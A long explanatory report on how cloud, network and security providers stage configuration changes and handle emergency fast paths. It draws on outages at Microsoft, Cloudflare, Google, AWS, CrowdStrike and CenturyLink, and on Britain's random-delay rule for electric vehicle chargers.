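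Microsoft has also built a separate fleet of servers for its own critical services, which runs on day-old settings. It has moved some of the services that failed in October onto this fleet. A bad change that causes a crash within a day shouldn't reach both fleets. Tiwari and colleagues report that in February 2026 engineers simulated the complete loss of Azure Front Door, and the critical services switched over without affecting traffic. Day-old settings would be less suitable for a customer who had just blocked an attacker, since switching to them would remove the block.

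Recovery took 4.5 hours because of another defect. Servers keep a local store of customers' settings, already translated into the form the software reads, and a master that can use this store recovers in about an hour. On 29 October the servers discarded the store and had to translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers from scratch. A bad entry now makes a server discard only that customer's settings.

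A further change, due for completion in April 2026, was meant to meet the 10-minute recovery target. A restarting server would load settings only for the customers usually active at its site, and fetch other customers' settings when someone requested their pages. This would also limit how many sites a fault reaches, because most sites would never load an inactive customer's faulty settings. However, some faults may stay hidden until the first visitor arrives, long after the rollout has ended, though only one worker should then fail.

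### From 45 minutes to 20

Microsoft blocked customers' changes for a week after the outage while it added safeguards. Once the block ended, customers' changes went through more stages with longer bake times.

| Date | Time for a customer's change to reach all sites |
|---|---|
| Before 29 October 2025 | 5–10 minutes |
| 29 October to 5 November 2025 | Changes blocked |
| December 2025 | about 45 minutes |
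| March 2026 | about 20 minutes |
| Expected by the end of April 2026 | about 15 minutes |

It is unclear whether Microsoft met the April target, so about 20 minutes is the latest confirmed figure.

The 45-minute delay was a burden for customers. According to a Microsoft help page from that period, a change submitted while an earlier one was still spreading had to wait for it to finish, and the two together took about 90 minutes. A customer who spotted a mistake a minute after submitting it therefore had to let it spread everywhere before the correction could start. Customers could clear outdated pages from Microsoft's sites only 100 addresses at a time, so clearing 256 took three batches, or about two and a quarter hours.

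Microsoft could shorten the delay again because it had changed how servers handle new settings. A server now processes them synchronously, completing each step before starting the next, and no longer reports success while risky work is still waiting in the background. Tiwari and colleagues say that any fault caused by incompatible settings now shows within 10 seconds at each stage. A one-minute bake time is ample for catching such a fault, but it would miss one that takes ten minutes to appear.

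Microsoft also gave every server an isolated test process, called the Food Taster, that handles no customer traffic and loads new settings first. The master loads them only if the Food Taster has done so without trouble, so settings that crash the Food Taster never reach the master or workers. In a drill in January 2026, engineers sent out deliberately broken settings. The Food Taster crashed, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and customer traffic continued as normal. If a master does crash, the workers now keep running with the last known good settings.

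With these safeguards, every server tests each change, so safety depends less on how slowly the change spreads. But the Food Taster can reject only settings that crash the software or fail its checks. A well-formed rule that sends a shop's visitors to the wrong server would pass in seconds. Settings that trigger a bug only under real traffic might also pass, because the Food Taster handles none. Cutting the delay from 45 minutes to 15 removes some protection against these faults without replacing it. Microsoft may reasonably accept that loss for mistakes in routing rules, which mostly harm the customer who made them.

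### Cloudflare's Snapstone

Cloudflare finished a similar overhaul in May 2026. Its central part is Snapstone, a system that bundles a settings change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the servers that have received it and rolls it back automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says its teams could already release settings this way, but it took each team a lot of work, so they did it inconsistently. Teams can now use Snapstone for any unit of configuration, whether a data file like the one that caused the November outage or a single switch like the one involved in December's.

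Servers also now keep using the old file, if they have one, when they can't read a new one. If they don't have one, they either let traffic through without the feature or block it, depending on which the responsible team has judged less harmful. This would probably have prevented the November outage without any delay, though bot scores would have been slightly outdated.

Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. In Workers, its service for running customers' programs, one copy handles only customers on the free plan and gets each change first. Less critical groups receive updates sooner and more often, while the most critical groups receive them more slowly. In one week that spring, the deployment process started more than 50 times, often with several releases spreading in parallel. Cloudflare expects that a change that broke Workers would now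 affect only a small percentage of its free customers before the system detected it and rolled it back.

When a release goes to free customers first, they test it for everyone else, though they haven't chosen to. They may miss faults in features that only large customers use. This order protects the most critical customers from faulty changes, but they also get security fixes last, and this group may include the sites that attackers most want to reach.

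### Google's regulation layer

A staged rollout protects only against changes that go through it. Three weeks before its larger outage, Azure Front Door had a smaller one because engineers had bypassed the rollout system during a manual clean-up. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google has tried to make such bypasses impossible in ordinary work on its data-centre networks. The paper reports that at least 58% of outages in these networks since 2018 came from management operations, such as upgrades, repairs and changes to settings. On average, each network has a hardware repair every 35 minutes and a software upgrade to its controllers every two weeks.

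CAPA puts a regulation layer between the programs that plan operations and the equipment that carries traffic. Developers can make the planning programs as complex as they like and give them a global view, but these programs can't change a switch directly. They send requests to the regulation layer, a small set of services with sole access to the equipment's management interfaces.

A program might reconfigure the links between one data centre and the rest of Google's network a quarter at a time. For each quarter, it first sends the regulation layer a request to drain the links by moving their traffic onto others. The layer checks that the program has permission, that the request is within the rate limits and that the remaining links have enough capacity. If they don't, the request waits until other operations have finished. The layer accepts the new settings only after the drain. The program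 then returns the links to service and starts on the next quarter. The layer monitors packet loss and other signs of trouble throughout, and it can reverse a drain that goes wrong partway.

The rate limits apply at every level, from a group of switches to the entire fleet, and an operation has to satisfy all of them. One rule might allow expansion work in only a few clusters (groups of servers that share one data-centre network) at a time. Another might require 15 minutes between operations on the four sections of a cluster's border, so that no cluster can lose more than a quarter of its outside capacity in that time. Google builds most parts of its networks with four such sections, and three are enough to carry the traffic.

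In one incident, a bug in Google's database of how its networks should look altered the entries for every cluster in the world. Other programs detected that the real networks no longer matched the database and, as designed, started a huge number of operations to reconfigure all the switches. The regulation layer let only a few through at a time and raised an alert about the unusual backlog. Those few did no harm because the programs had to drain each switch before changing it.

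Rate limits were much less effective alone. Google already had some in place during most of the outages that Liu and colleagues studied, but operations could still cause what they call "slow wrecks", in which a network gradually gets worse until it fails. In another incident, a program removed many switches that were in use. The monitoring system relied on test programs running on machines behind those switches and shut the test programs down as the switches disappeared, so it recorded no packet loss. Liu and colleagues concluded that a rate limit would not have stopped this, because the health signal had also failed. Checking that each switch carried no traffic before removing it would have prevented the incident.

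Liu and colleagues counted an incident whenever an operation caused a cluster to lose at least 5% of its test packets for five minutes or longer. The figures below are adjusted for fleet size, with 2018 set at 1.

| Measure | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1.0 | 2.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Total duration | 1.0 | 5.96 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Incidents fell by 73% between 2018 and 2022, and their total duration by 82%. Google introduced CAPA's parts over several years and had no control group, because its customers wouldn't have tolerated an experiment. Liu and colleagues accept that they can't prove causation, but they credit CAPA with most of the improvement because it was the company's main investment in reliability.

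The fall in outage duration is weaker evidence than the fall in the number of incidents. A single outage in 2019 accounts for 73% of the total duration over all five years, so a few years with little downtime could be luck. The number of incidents is steadier, at about a quarter of the 2018 level for three years running. Each affected cluster is counted as a separate incident, so the number would fall if engineers made as many mistakes as before but each mistake affected fewer clusters, which is the effect a cap on reach should have.

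A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad change only if its groups can fail separately. The 2019 outage began with a change meant for one scheduler, the system that decides which programs run on which machines. The change shut down network controllers across many zones because one component managed the controllers of several clusters.

Liu and colleagues also reviewed each outage from those years. They judged that CAPA prevented or lessened 84% of them, or would have if it had been in place. Rate limits combined with monitoring and automatic stops applied to 74%, and the capacity check to 47%. Judgements made in hindsight are often generous, but Google requires its engineers to recreate the conditions of an outage in a test system and confirm that the new safeguard works.

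Under CAPA, a request that never satisfies the rules can wait indefinitely and block the requests behind it until a person steps in. Some customers also complain when a drain leaves too little capacity for their low-priority traffic.

Google does not limit how quickly controllers inside each cluster can change routes, even though such changes have caused outages. Its engineers considered a limit but decided against it, because a network has to respond at once when a link breaks. They accept the risk as long as failures are rare and stay within one cluster. BGP messages have to travel between clusters, however, so the border routers also hold fixed routes to use if the ordinary ones disappear.

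### Changes that wait too long

A delayed configuration change can go out of date before it takes effect. On the night of 19 October 2025, a delayed update made DynamoDB, a database service on which much of Amazon Web Services (AWS) depends, unreachable in northern Virginia. This delay was unintentional, but delaying a change on purpose creates the same risk.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes the programs that maintain the service's DNS records. A planner regularly writes a new plan listing which load balancers (systems that distribute requests among servers) should receive traffic. Three enactors, which work independently in case one fails, apply the latest plan to one address after another. Before an enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

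That night one enactor was unusually delayed partway through its list. Meanwhile the planner wrote many newer plans, and another enactor quickly applied one of them to every address. The slow enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its own old one. The faster enactor was clearing away plans much older than its own, and it deleted the old plan now in use. This left the main address pointing to nothing and the system in an inconsistent state, so no enactor could apply a new plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand and restored the records at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure.

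The slow enactor could have avoided this by rechecking the version each time it wrote to an address. An operator who holds changes for a day needs a similar check. Somebody approves a change for the network as it is at that moment, and in the cloud network that *RoutingBench* describes, about 43 other changes would take effect during that day. The system should test the change again just before it takes effect and send it back if the settings it was meant to alter have since changed.

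Delayed changes also tend to arrive together. When DynamoDB recovered, AWS's system for launching virtual servers had such a large backlog that tasks timed out and went back into the queue. The launch system began to recover only after 4:14 a.m., when engineers restricted new work and restarted some of its machines. Network settings for newly launched servers then piled up in the next system, which returned to normal speed at 10:36 a.m.

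One of Microsoft's own speed caps caused a similar surge on 30 September 2026. A temporary restriction had paused operating-system updates for a group of gateways, the devices that connect customers' networks to its cloud. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed within a short time, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The gateways restarted and requested their settings from a shared control service, which an earlier change had made slower at handling such requests. The service couldn't keep up, and customers in 33 regions had intermittent trouble managing their networks for almost six hours.

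Some customers also lost their connections, for a reason similar to the one at Azure Front Door. The rollout was supposed to update one gateway, confirm that it was healthy and only then update its backup. But a restarted gateway counted as healthy before it had recovered its settings and routes, so the rollout went on to the backup, and for a while neither worked. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the gateways fell back on the last known good settings stored locally, and the connections returned.

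Microsoft now intends to resume paused updates in stages. An operator who pauses changes therefore needs a separate limit on how quickly they resume. Too many updates can also run at once without a pause if many machines follow the same schedule. Gergely recalls a 2023 outage that cost Datadog $5 million. Datadog had spread its machines across three cloud providers, but the machines all installed an operating-system update in the same time window.

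### A limit on removing capacity

In a further phase of the AWS outage, automatic safety checks took working equipment out of service. From 5:30 a.m., the system that checks the health of load balancers was bringing new servers into use before their network settings had arrived. Its checks on sound equipment alternated between failing and passing, and after each failure the system removed capacity that customers needed. This switching overloaded the system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover, which moved traffic away from whole availability zones, the separate groups of data centres that make up a region. Engineers stopped the failovers by hand at 9:36 a.m.

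AWS then announced a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. Suppose a load balancer has 12 servers, four in each of three zones, and may remove at most four. If the checks fail in one zone, it removes those four servers. If they fail in all three, it removes four and keeps using the other eight, although they appear to be broken. This keeps most of the service running if the checks are wrong, and loses little if they are right, because there was nowhere better to send the traffic. The limit does harm when exactly two zones have actually failed. The load balancer then sends half of its traffic to failed servers, though the four healthy ones might have handled at least part of it.

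A cap on automatic removals might also have helped during Microsoft's outage in Sweden the day before its gateway problem. An automatic check restarted any server that couldn't connect to its database. The database was healthy, but the servers had run out of network connections, and each restart left fewer servers to share the load. Several of Microsoft's AI services in the region were unreliable for nearly six hours, and began to recover when engineers changed the check so it no longer depended on the database.

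As announced, AWS's limit applies to each load balancer separately. The routers at Optus also had separate limits, and about 90 of them disconnected themselves at the same time. If faulty health checks affected thousands of load balancers at once, each could still remove as much as its limit allows. To restrict the total, AWS would need a limit for the whole region, like the limits Google's regulation layer applies across its fleet.

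## Emergency channels that skip the delay

Operators that stage their changes often keep a fast path for urgent ones, because some attacks do more harm in an hour than a faulty change would. Suppose an attack has taken down half of an operator's 200 sites, and a new filter would stop it. Holding the filter for an hour adds 6,000 site-minutes of downtime. Most filters aren't faulty, and sending a faulty one everywhere at once would add at most 3,000 site-minutes if operators again need 5 minutes to notice the fault and 10 to repair it.

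The case for speed is stronger when the attack is a break-in, because the theft of customer data can't be undone, while an outage ends when the operator reverses the change that caused it. The React flaw that Cloudflare was dealing with in December 2025 let attackers run their own programs on a website's server without logging in, and React's developers gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to TechInformed.

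In four outages between 2020 and 2025, however, the change that skipped the delay seems to have been routine work that could have waited.

### Turning off a test tool at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's firewall for websites holds the contents of each request in memory while it checks for signs of an attack. Cloudflare (2025) explained on the day of the outage that engineers had begun raising the amount it could hold from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers who used React. While releasing this change gradually, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so they turned it off. They did this through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds, even though turning off the tool was less urgent than the change they were releasing gradually.

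The switch was part of a killswitch system that Cloudflare had built to disable malfunctioning firewall rules quickly. Engineers had used it in several earlier incidents, and they followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule whose action is to run another set of rules. The older version of Cloudflare's software correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the results of running it. There were none, so visitors got an error instead of a page. The bug had been in the code for many years. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that a system meant to improve reliability had caused the failure.

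The change went out at 08:47 UTC and covered the whole network by 08:48. Automated alarms followed at 08:50. Engineers sent the reversal at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The fault affected only customers who were still on the older software and used a standard set of Cloudflare's rules, but their sites accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. The channel spread the reversal as quickly as the original change, so nearly all of the 25 minutes went to finding the cause and deciding what to do.

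After its November outage, Cloudflare promised to release settings gradually, but it hadn't finished that work when the December outage occurred. It then stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to contain and reverse them. In 2026 it introduced Snapstone, a system for releasing settings in stages.

### CrowdStrike's threat updates

CrowdStrike provides security software to some 29,000 customers, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update*. The software, called the Falcon sensor, runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault in the sensor can crash the whole machine.

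CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two channels for changes. CrowdStrike tests each new version of the sensor extensively, then releases it to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other channel carried descriptions of attackers' behaviour, which the sensor uses to recognise new threats without new code. CrowdStrike didn't release these updates in stages, and choosing an older sensor version didn't delay them.

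At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update of this kind to collect data on possible new attack techniques. It described the release as part of its regular operations. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the update format, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates in this format accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it. One of the new entries required a specific comparison there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The program that CrowdStrike used to check updates before release was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

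CrowdStrike said it trusted the new updates partly because four earlier ones in the same format had worked as expected. But none of the four had used the faulty part, so their success was weak evidence that the new ones would work.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, at 05:27. This protected machines that connected later but did much less for those that had already crashed. The update was a file on each machine's disk, and the sensor loads early in Windows startup, so a machine could crash again before it had downloaded a correction. Ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

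CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of its list. It now also releases threat updates in stages, waiting after each one to check for problems, and lets customers choose when and where to accept them. Computers crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of a common kind of event, so even a short first stage would probably have revealed the problem.

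### How Flowspec works

Flowspec is an extension of BGP that lets routers announce traffic filters to one another much as they announce routes. *Dissemination of Flow Specification Rules*, by Loibl, Hares and colleagues, gives the example of a filter for all packets sent to a block of 256 addresses on port 25, which mail servers use. A filter can also specify source addresses, packet lengths and other properties, and a packet has to match every property listed. Each filter comes with an action, such as discarding the matching packets, limiting their rate or redirecting them.

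Flowspec lets the victim of a denial-of-service attack ask its provider to discard the flood of traffic where it enters the provider's network. Filtering at the victim's end can be too late, because the flood may already have filled the victim's connection.

A network that could filter any traffic it liked could cut off anyone, so under the current standard a router by default accepts a filter only if it meets three conditions:

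- The filter names a destination prefix.
- It comes from the same source as the router's best route to that destination.
- No other neighbouring AS has announced a more specific route inside that prefix.

If AS 100 announces a block of addresses, for instance, it can ask its provider to filter traffic to that block but not traffic to AS 200. If AS 200 announces a small piece of the block, AS 100 can no longer ask for the whole block to be filtered. Loibl and colleagues reason that a provider does no extra harm by discarding AS 100's incoming traffic earlier, because AS 100 could discard it anyway.

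The checks are looser inside a network. A router assumes that another router in the same AS has already checked any filter it passes on. An operator can also drop the requirement that a filter specify a destination, in which case the other two conditions no longer apply either. In *Revised Validation Procedure for BGP Flow Specifications*, Uttaro, Alcaide and colleagues relaxed the standard further so that one central controller can issue filters for a whole network, because issuing them separately at thousands of border routers is impractical. They concede that a router inside the network could now send a rogue filter, but argue that the network is safer overall because its operator can respond to attacks more readily.

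These rules limit who may issue a filter and whose traffic it may affect. They don't test whether the filter is sensible.

### The CenturyLink outage

On 30 August 2020, a filter that CenturyLink had issued inside its own network disabled much of that network for over four hours. CenturyLink, also known as Level 3, was one of the world's largest carriers of internet traffic. A customer had asked it to block traffic from one address. Medina and Kesavan's *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis* cites the company's explanation to customers that the filter had wildcards, which match any value, where the address should have been. CenturyLink's filtering safeguards also failed. It was about 4 a.m. at Level 3's headquarters in Denver, a time when networks often make routine updates.

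The filter blocked BGP, the same protocol that distributed it. CenturyLink blamed an "offending flowspec announcement" for the trouble with its BGP sessions, in a statement quoted in Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet*. In *August 30th 2020*, an outside reconstruction, Prince (2020) suggests that each router dropped its sessions when it received the filter. Losing the sessions also removed the filter, so the router could reconnect and work through a long list of announcements until it reached the filter again.

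Medina and Kesavan describe the same loop, and the public BGP records fit it. The internet normally produces up to 2 megabytes of BGP updates every 15 minutes. During the outage, this rose to more than 26 megabytes and stayed high. If the filter had blocked BGP only once, the updates would have risen briefly and then fallen.

Customers couldn't easily escape the outage by switching providers. Many withdrew their routes from CenturyLink, but its routers kept announcing them to the rest of the internet, so traffic still flowed into the failed network. In *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues*, a message to a mailing list about outages, Bush (2020) considered these stuck routes the more damaging problem and complained that CenturyLink's report ignored them. In the same discussion, Lewis (2020) thought the company's own staff might not have fully understood what had happened.

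CenturyLink knew of a problem by 10:04 UTC, but its engineers didn't identify the filter until about 14:00. They blocked it at 14:14, according to the news site btw.media, which draws on the company's outage report. In an update at about 15:00, CenturyLink described sessions re-forming as a correction spread through the network (reproduced in Ullrich, 2020, *CenturyLink Outage Causing Internet Wide Problems*). Prince puts the end of the outage at around 14:30, and Medina and Kesavan at around 15:30. CenturyLink had also asked at least one other large provider, Telia, to disconnect from it, which reduced the number of announcements its routers had to process.

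Cloudflare had caused an outage of its own with a Flowspec filter more than seven years earlier. Prince says it no longer uses Flowspec.

### Azure Front Door's manual override

On 7 October 2025, a customer's change triggered a bug in Azure Front Door's control plane, which produced settings that the servers couldn't handle. The staged rollout stopped these settings at the first test sites, but the bad data stayed in the system. On 9 October, engineers tried to clear it by hand in a way that bypassed the protection, and it moved on to the next stage, where it triggered another bug and crashed servers at some sites. Tiwari and colleagues put the effect on availability at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa, but don't state how long it lasted.

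Nothing in their account suggests that the clean-up was urgent. A blocked change can look like a fault in the rollout system, and an engineer trying to restart the system may not ask why it stopped. If the tool had required an explanation of the original block before allowing an override, somebody might have found the bug on 7 October.

Microsoft now sends every clean-up through the same stages and health checks as an ordinary change, with no bypass. This would have prevented the outage, but a rule with no exceptions could also block an emergency repair. Later the same month, the programs that maintained DynamoDB's addresses at AWS got stuck, and only manual repair restored the service. Without a manual route, AWS would have had to wait for its automation to recover by itself.

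### Why some repairs took so much longer

| Outage | Change that skipped the delay | Reach | Time until reversal | Further time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenturyLink, 2020 | A traffic filter for one customer | The company's network worldwide | about 4 hours | about 15 to 75 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A routine threat update | Windows machines that received it while online | 78 minutes | up to ten days for most machines |
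| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | A manual clean-up | Some sites, mainly in Europe and Africa | not stated | not stated |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Turning off a test tool | Sites with about 28% of its traffic | 24 minutes | about 1 minute |

Recovery was quick if the equipment could still receive a correction. Cloudflare's servers were returning errors to visitors, but they still accepted new settings. CrowdStrike's update crashed the machines that needed the correction, and CenturyLink's filter interrupted the sessions that distributed its routes and filters. Before using a fast path, an operator should ask whether the change could disable the channel needed to reverse it. If it could, the operator needs either to test the change on a few devices first, even in an emergency, or to have a separate way to reach the equipment.

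### What the remedies cost in an emergency

Critics can object that any safeguard on an emergency channel adds delay when delay does the most harm. This objection applies more strongly to some safeguards than to others.

Restricting what an emergency channel can send need not cause a noticeable delay. A program could have rejected CenturyLink's filter in milliseconds for failing to name a single address. Engineers lose time when an unfamiliar attack calls for a broader filter than the rule allows and they have to find someone who can make an exception. Restricting who can use the channel causes more trouble, because the restriction also applies to repairs. Cloudflare reports that before 2026 only a handful of its staff could use its "break glass" procedures, which give engineers extra access in an emergency, and that these procedures gave access to few of the tools they needed.

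A short first stage always adds delay, but the delay can be small. Suppose an operator sends an emergency change to two of its 200 sites, waits the five minutes it takes to notice a fault, and then sends it to the rest. If the change is faulty and disrupts each site it reaches for 15 minutes, the damage is 30 site-minutes instead of 3,000. If the change is sound, 198 sites get it five minutes late, a total delay of 990 site-minutes.

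Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay does. If a minute of failure does 20 times the harm of a minute's delay, as in the earlier example, the first stage is worthwhile once about one emergency change in 60 is faulty. If every site is already down and the change would restore them, a minute's delay is as bad as a minute of failure, and the first stage is worthwhile only if at least one change in four is faulty. So the critics are right about the worst emergencies, but these are probably rare, and none of the four outages began as one.

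A first stage caught the fault at Azure Front Door and would probably have caught Cloudflare's and CrowdStrike's, since both showed almost immediately. A first stage is harder to arrange for Flowspec because routers pass filters on to one another. But Loibl and colleagues note that operators can turn off this exchange on particular sessions, so an operator could try each filter on a router that can't pass it on.

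Automatic expiry undoes an emergency change after a set time unless somebody confirms it, without delaying the change at the start. If Cloudflare's switch had expired after ten minutes, the outage would have ended at about 08:57 instead of 09:12. However, a filter that expires during a long attack lets the attack back in, and the people who should renew it may be busy. The timer's location also matters, since a timer on a crashed Windows machine can't run. In the CenturyLink outage, if the reconstruction is right, routers discarded the bad filter each time their sessions dropped and got it back each time they reconnected, so only an expiry at the source of the filter would have ended the loop.

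Rehearsed emergency access makes repairs faster. Cloudflare controls its staff's access with its own security products, so a network failure could lock out the people trying to repair it. According to Cloudflare, many customers were similarly locked out of their settings in November 2025, when a bot test that the company runs on its control panel's login page failed. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 people. Each backup also adds a way in that an intruder might find. Requiring a second person's approval would make it safer, but that approval takes time to obtain.

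The final remedy is a fast rollback to the last known good configuration, which shortens an outage without delaying the original change. During an attack, though, a rollback may remove the block that was protecting customers. The rollback tool can also be faulty, as Cloudflare's killswitch was. Engineers used it to disable one part of a configuration, which created a combination that had never run before. Restoring a complete earlier version is usually safer because that version has already handled real traffic. An operator can also test rollbacks regularly on a small group of servers when nothing is wrong.

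### Do errors and attackers prefer the fast path?

The four outages show that routine work tends to end up on a fast path, and they might suggest that errors tend to come through it too. Cloudflare's engineers wanted to turn off a test tool, CrowdStrike was collecting data, and Microsoft's engineers were tidying up. Nobody had reserved these channels for emergencies or, in Microsoft's case, prevented people from bypassing the usual one, so people used whatever was convenient.

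Well-known outages caused by fast-path changes don't show that such changes are more likely to be faulty. Suppose one change in a thousand is faulty in both channels. A staged rollout stops most of its faults after they reach 1% of the servers, and few people outside the company hear about them. A fault in the fast path reaches every server and makes the news. Most well-known outages would then be fast-path failures, even though the error rates were the same. To compare the rates, an operator would have to count all the changes in each channel, including those that caused no trouble, and the published accounts of these outages don't give such counts. The ordinary channel can also fail badly: the change that caused Azure Front Door's outage of 29 October went through every stage and did far more harm than a change that had bypassed the stages three weeks earlier.

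An operator could measure how many of the changes sent through the emergency channel were urgent. If most were not, moving the non-urgent ones to the staged channel would reduce the risk without slowing any response to an attack.

The claim about attackers is an inference. Cloudflare ruled out an attack, and the accounts of the other three outages describe mistakes. But an attacker could match the reach and speed of these accidents. Someone who had taken over CrowdStrike's update channel in July 2024 could have reached at least as many machines in the same 78 minutes. We can't infer from the accidents how likely such a takeover is, or how long it would take to notice one. The Windows crashes were obvious, whereas an attacker's update might have caused no visible symptoms.

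Flowspec's design offers some more direct evidence. At many internet exchanges, a shared machine called a route server passes announcements between networks without adding its own AS number to the path. Uttaro and colleagues warn that a network connected to one could send a filter under another network's AS number, and that a router on the far side cannot detect this. The route server itself may be able to detect it. They describe this as a weakness in the design and report no attack that used it.

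How much an attacker gains from speed depends on their aim. Someone who wants to cause an outage gains a lot, because the damage is visible and a staged rollout would probably stop it early. Cloudflare's mistake reached all its servers two minutes before the first alarm. A spy who wants to stay unnoticed for months gains little from saving 20 minutes, and may prefer the ordinary channel if colleagues check emergency changes more closely. Many attackers use whatever access they can get. The intruder at Orange España used an ordinary account with a weak password, and the intruder's changes took the usual time to spread.

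An attacker may also be able to exploit a fast path without access to it. Loibl and colleagues note that some operators already use systems that detect malicious traffic and issue filters automatically. An attacker could forge packets that appear to come from a legitimate service, causing the operator's system to block that service everywhere within seconds. A delay of a few minutes would help little, because the attacker could keep sending forged traffic throughout the check. A list of addresses that no automatic filter may block would protect the services on it without slowing other filters.

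## Random delays and ramp limits in electricity and industrial control

In a power grid, a setting that is right for each device can still cause a blackout if too many devices act on it at once. The grid stores very little energy, so power stations must produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use from second to second. Britain therefore requires new home and workplace car chargers to wait a random time before obeying most commands. Industrial plants can similarly limit how far and how fast anyone may change a process's settings.

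### What happens when demand jumps

The British grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), which reflects how fast its large generators spin. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators supply the difference from the energy of their motion and slow down, so the frequency falls. If demand suddenly drops, they speed up and the frequency rises. If the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, relays automatically begin to disconnect whole districts to save the rest of the grid.

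Before anything responds, the frequency falls each second by

f × P / (2E)

where f is the normal frequency, P is the shortfall in power and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose E is 120 gigawatt-seconds, a plausible figure for a day when wind and solar farms supply much of the power. A sudden shortfall of 1.8 gigawatts (GW) then lowers the frequency by 0.375 Hz per second, and it reaches 48.8 Hz in about three seconds.

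The planning standard for the British grid requires it to withstand a sudden loss of up to 1.8 GW of supply. Reserves for every conceivable failure would cost too much, so the standard lists severe events that must not cause blackouts, as Sygensys explains in *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for the company that then ran the grid. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost about 1.9 GW within a minute and a half, nearly twice what the operator had reserves for that day. Relays cut off over a million customers. The disturbance also affected more than 500 rail services, partly because some trains shut down automatically when the frequency fell and couldn't restart without a technician.

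### One million chargers

A typical home charger draws 7 kilowatts, which is trivial for the grid. About 257,000 of them draw as much as the largest planned loss, and one million draw 7 GW, nearly four times that loss. If all one million started together, the frequency in the example above would fall to 48.8 Hz in 0.8 seconds.

If each charger instead waited a random time of up to ten minutes, demand would rise by about 12 megawatts (MW) a second. Even if nothing responded, the frequency would take about half a minute to reach 48.8 Hz, and in practice generators and batteries would respond long before then. The rise would be fairly steady, with about 1,667 chargers starting each second, usually give or take a few dozen.

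| Longest random delay | Rise in demand | Time until the rise exceeds 1.8 GW | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 GW at once | immediate | none |
| 10 minutes | 12 MW per second | about 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 4 MW per second | about 8 minutes | 15 minutes |

The delay slows the rise in demand but doesn't reduce its size. The operator still has to supply an extra 7 GW after ten minutes, and demand rises steeply, by 700 MW a minute. By comparison, each undersea cable between Britain and its neighbours normally changes its flow by no more than 100 MW a minute. If the chargers start every night when a cheap tariff begins, the operator can have power stations ready. If they start because of a software error, reserves sized for a 1.8 GW loss run out after two and a half minutes unless the operator finds more.

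A million chargers is a plausible assumption. Sygensys cites forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in Britain by 2035, and calculates that if only 2% of their chargers switched on together, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 GW. Sygensys is a start-up that develops products for this problem, so it has an interest in making the danger seem urgent, but its arithmetic is easy to check. It expects random delays to soften such jumps but still leave rapid ramps of several gigawatts. It also questions whether tariffs that change price on the half-hour will remain workable once up to half of demand responds to price.

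### The British rule for car chargers

The UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* have required the random delay since 30 June 2022. They cover new chargers sold in Great Britain for homes and workplaces, but not public chargers or rapid ones of 50 kilowatts or more.

An electric vehicle charger must wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging a vehicle or changes the rate of charging. It picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second. The charger must also be capable of random delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable, so a future government could lengthen the delay without anyone replacing a charger.

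The delay doesn't apply in three situations:

- The owner or another user has overridden it. The charger must refuse an override that could endanger somebody.
- Another device, such as a smart meter, has already applied an equivalent random delay.
- The charger is providing a "response" service, in which a third party controls it to help balance the grid.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022) adds three cases in which the regulator does not currently intend to enforce the delay: when a charger draws on the owner's solar panels, when it draws on a battery on the premises, and when it has to slow down to stay within the limit of the building's connection. In the last case, waiting ten minutes could overload the connection.

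According to the guidance, the delay is mainly meant to keep many chargers from starting at once when power returns after an outage or when a tariff changes price. It also applies to reductions, because the regulator is concerned about sudden drops in demand too.

The ten-minute default delay was a compromise. Many respondents to the government's consultation supported a delay but worried that it would annoy drivers, and asked for an override and a short maximum. The Department for Transport's *Electric Vehicle Smart Charging* (2021) adopted both. Britain's smart meters already used random delays, which gave the department a precedent. It expected that the default might have to rise as electric cars became more common. Centrica, an energy supplier, had objected in 2019 that a ten-minute delay would disrupt vehicles taking part in demand response, the adjustment of electricity use to help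 the grid. The exemption for response services addresses much of that objection.

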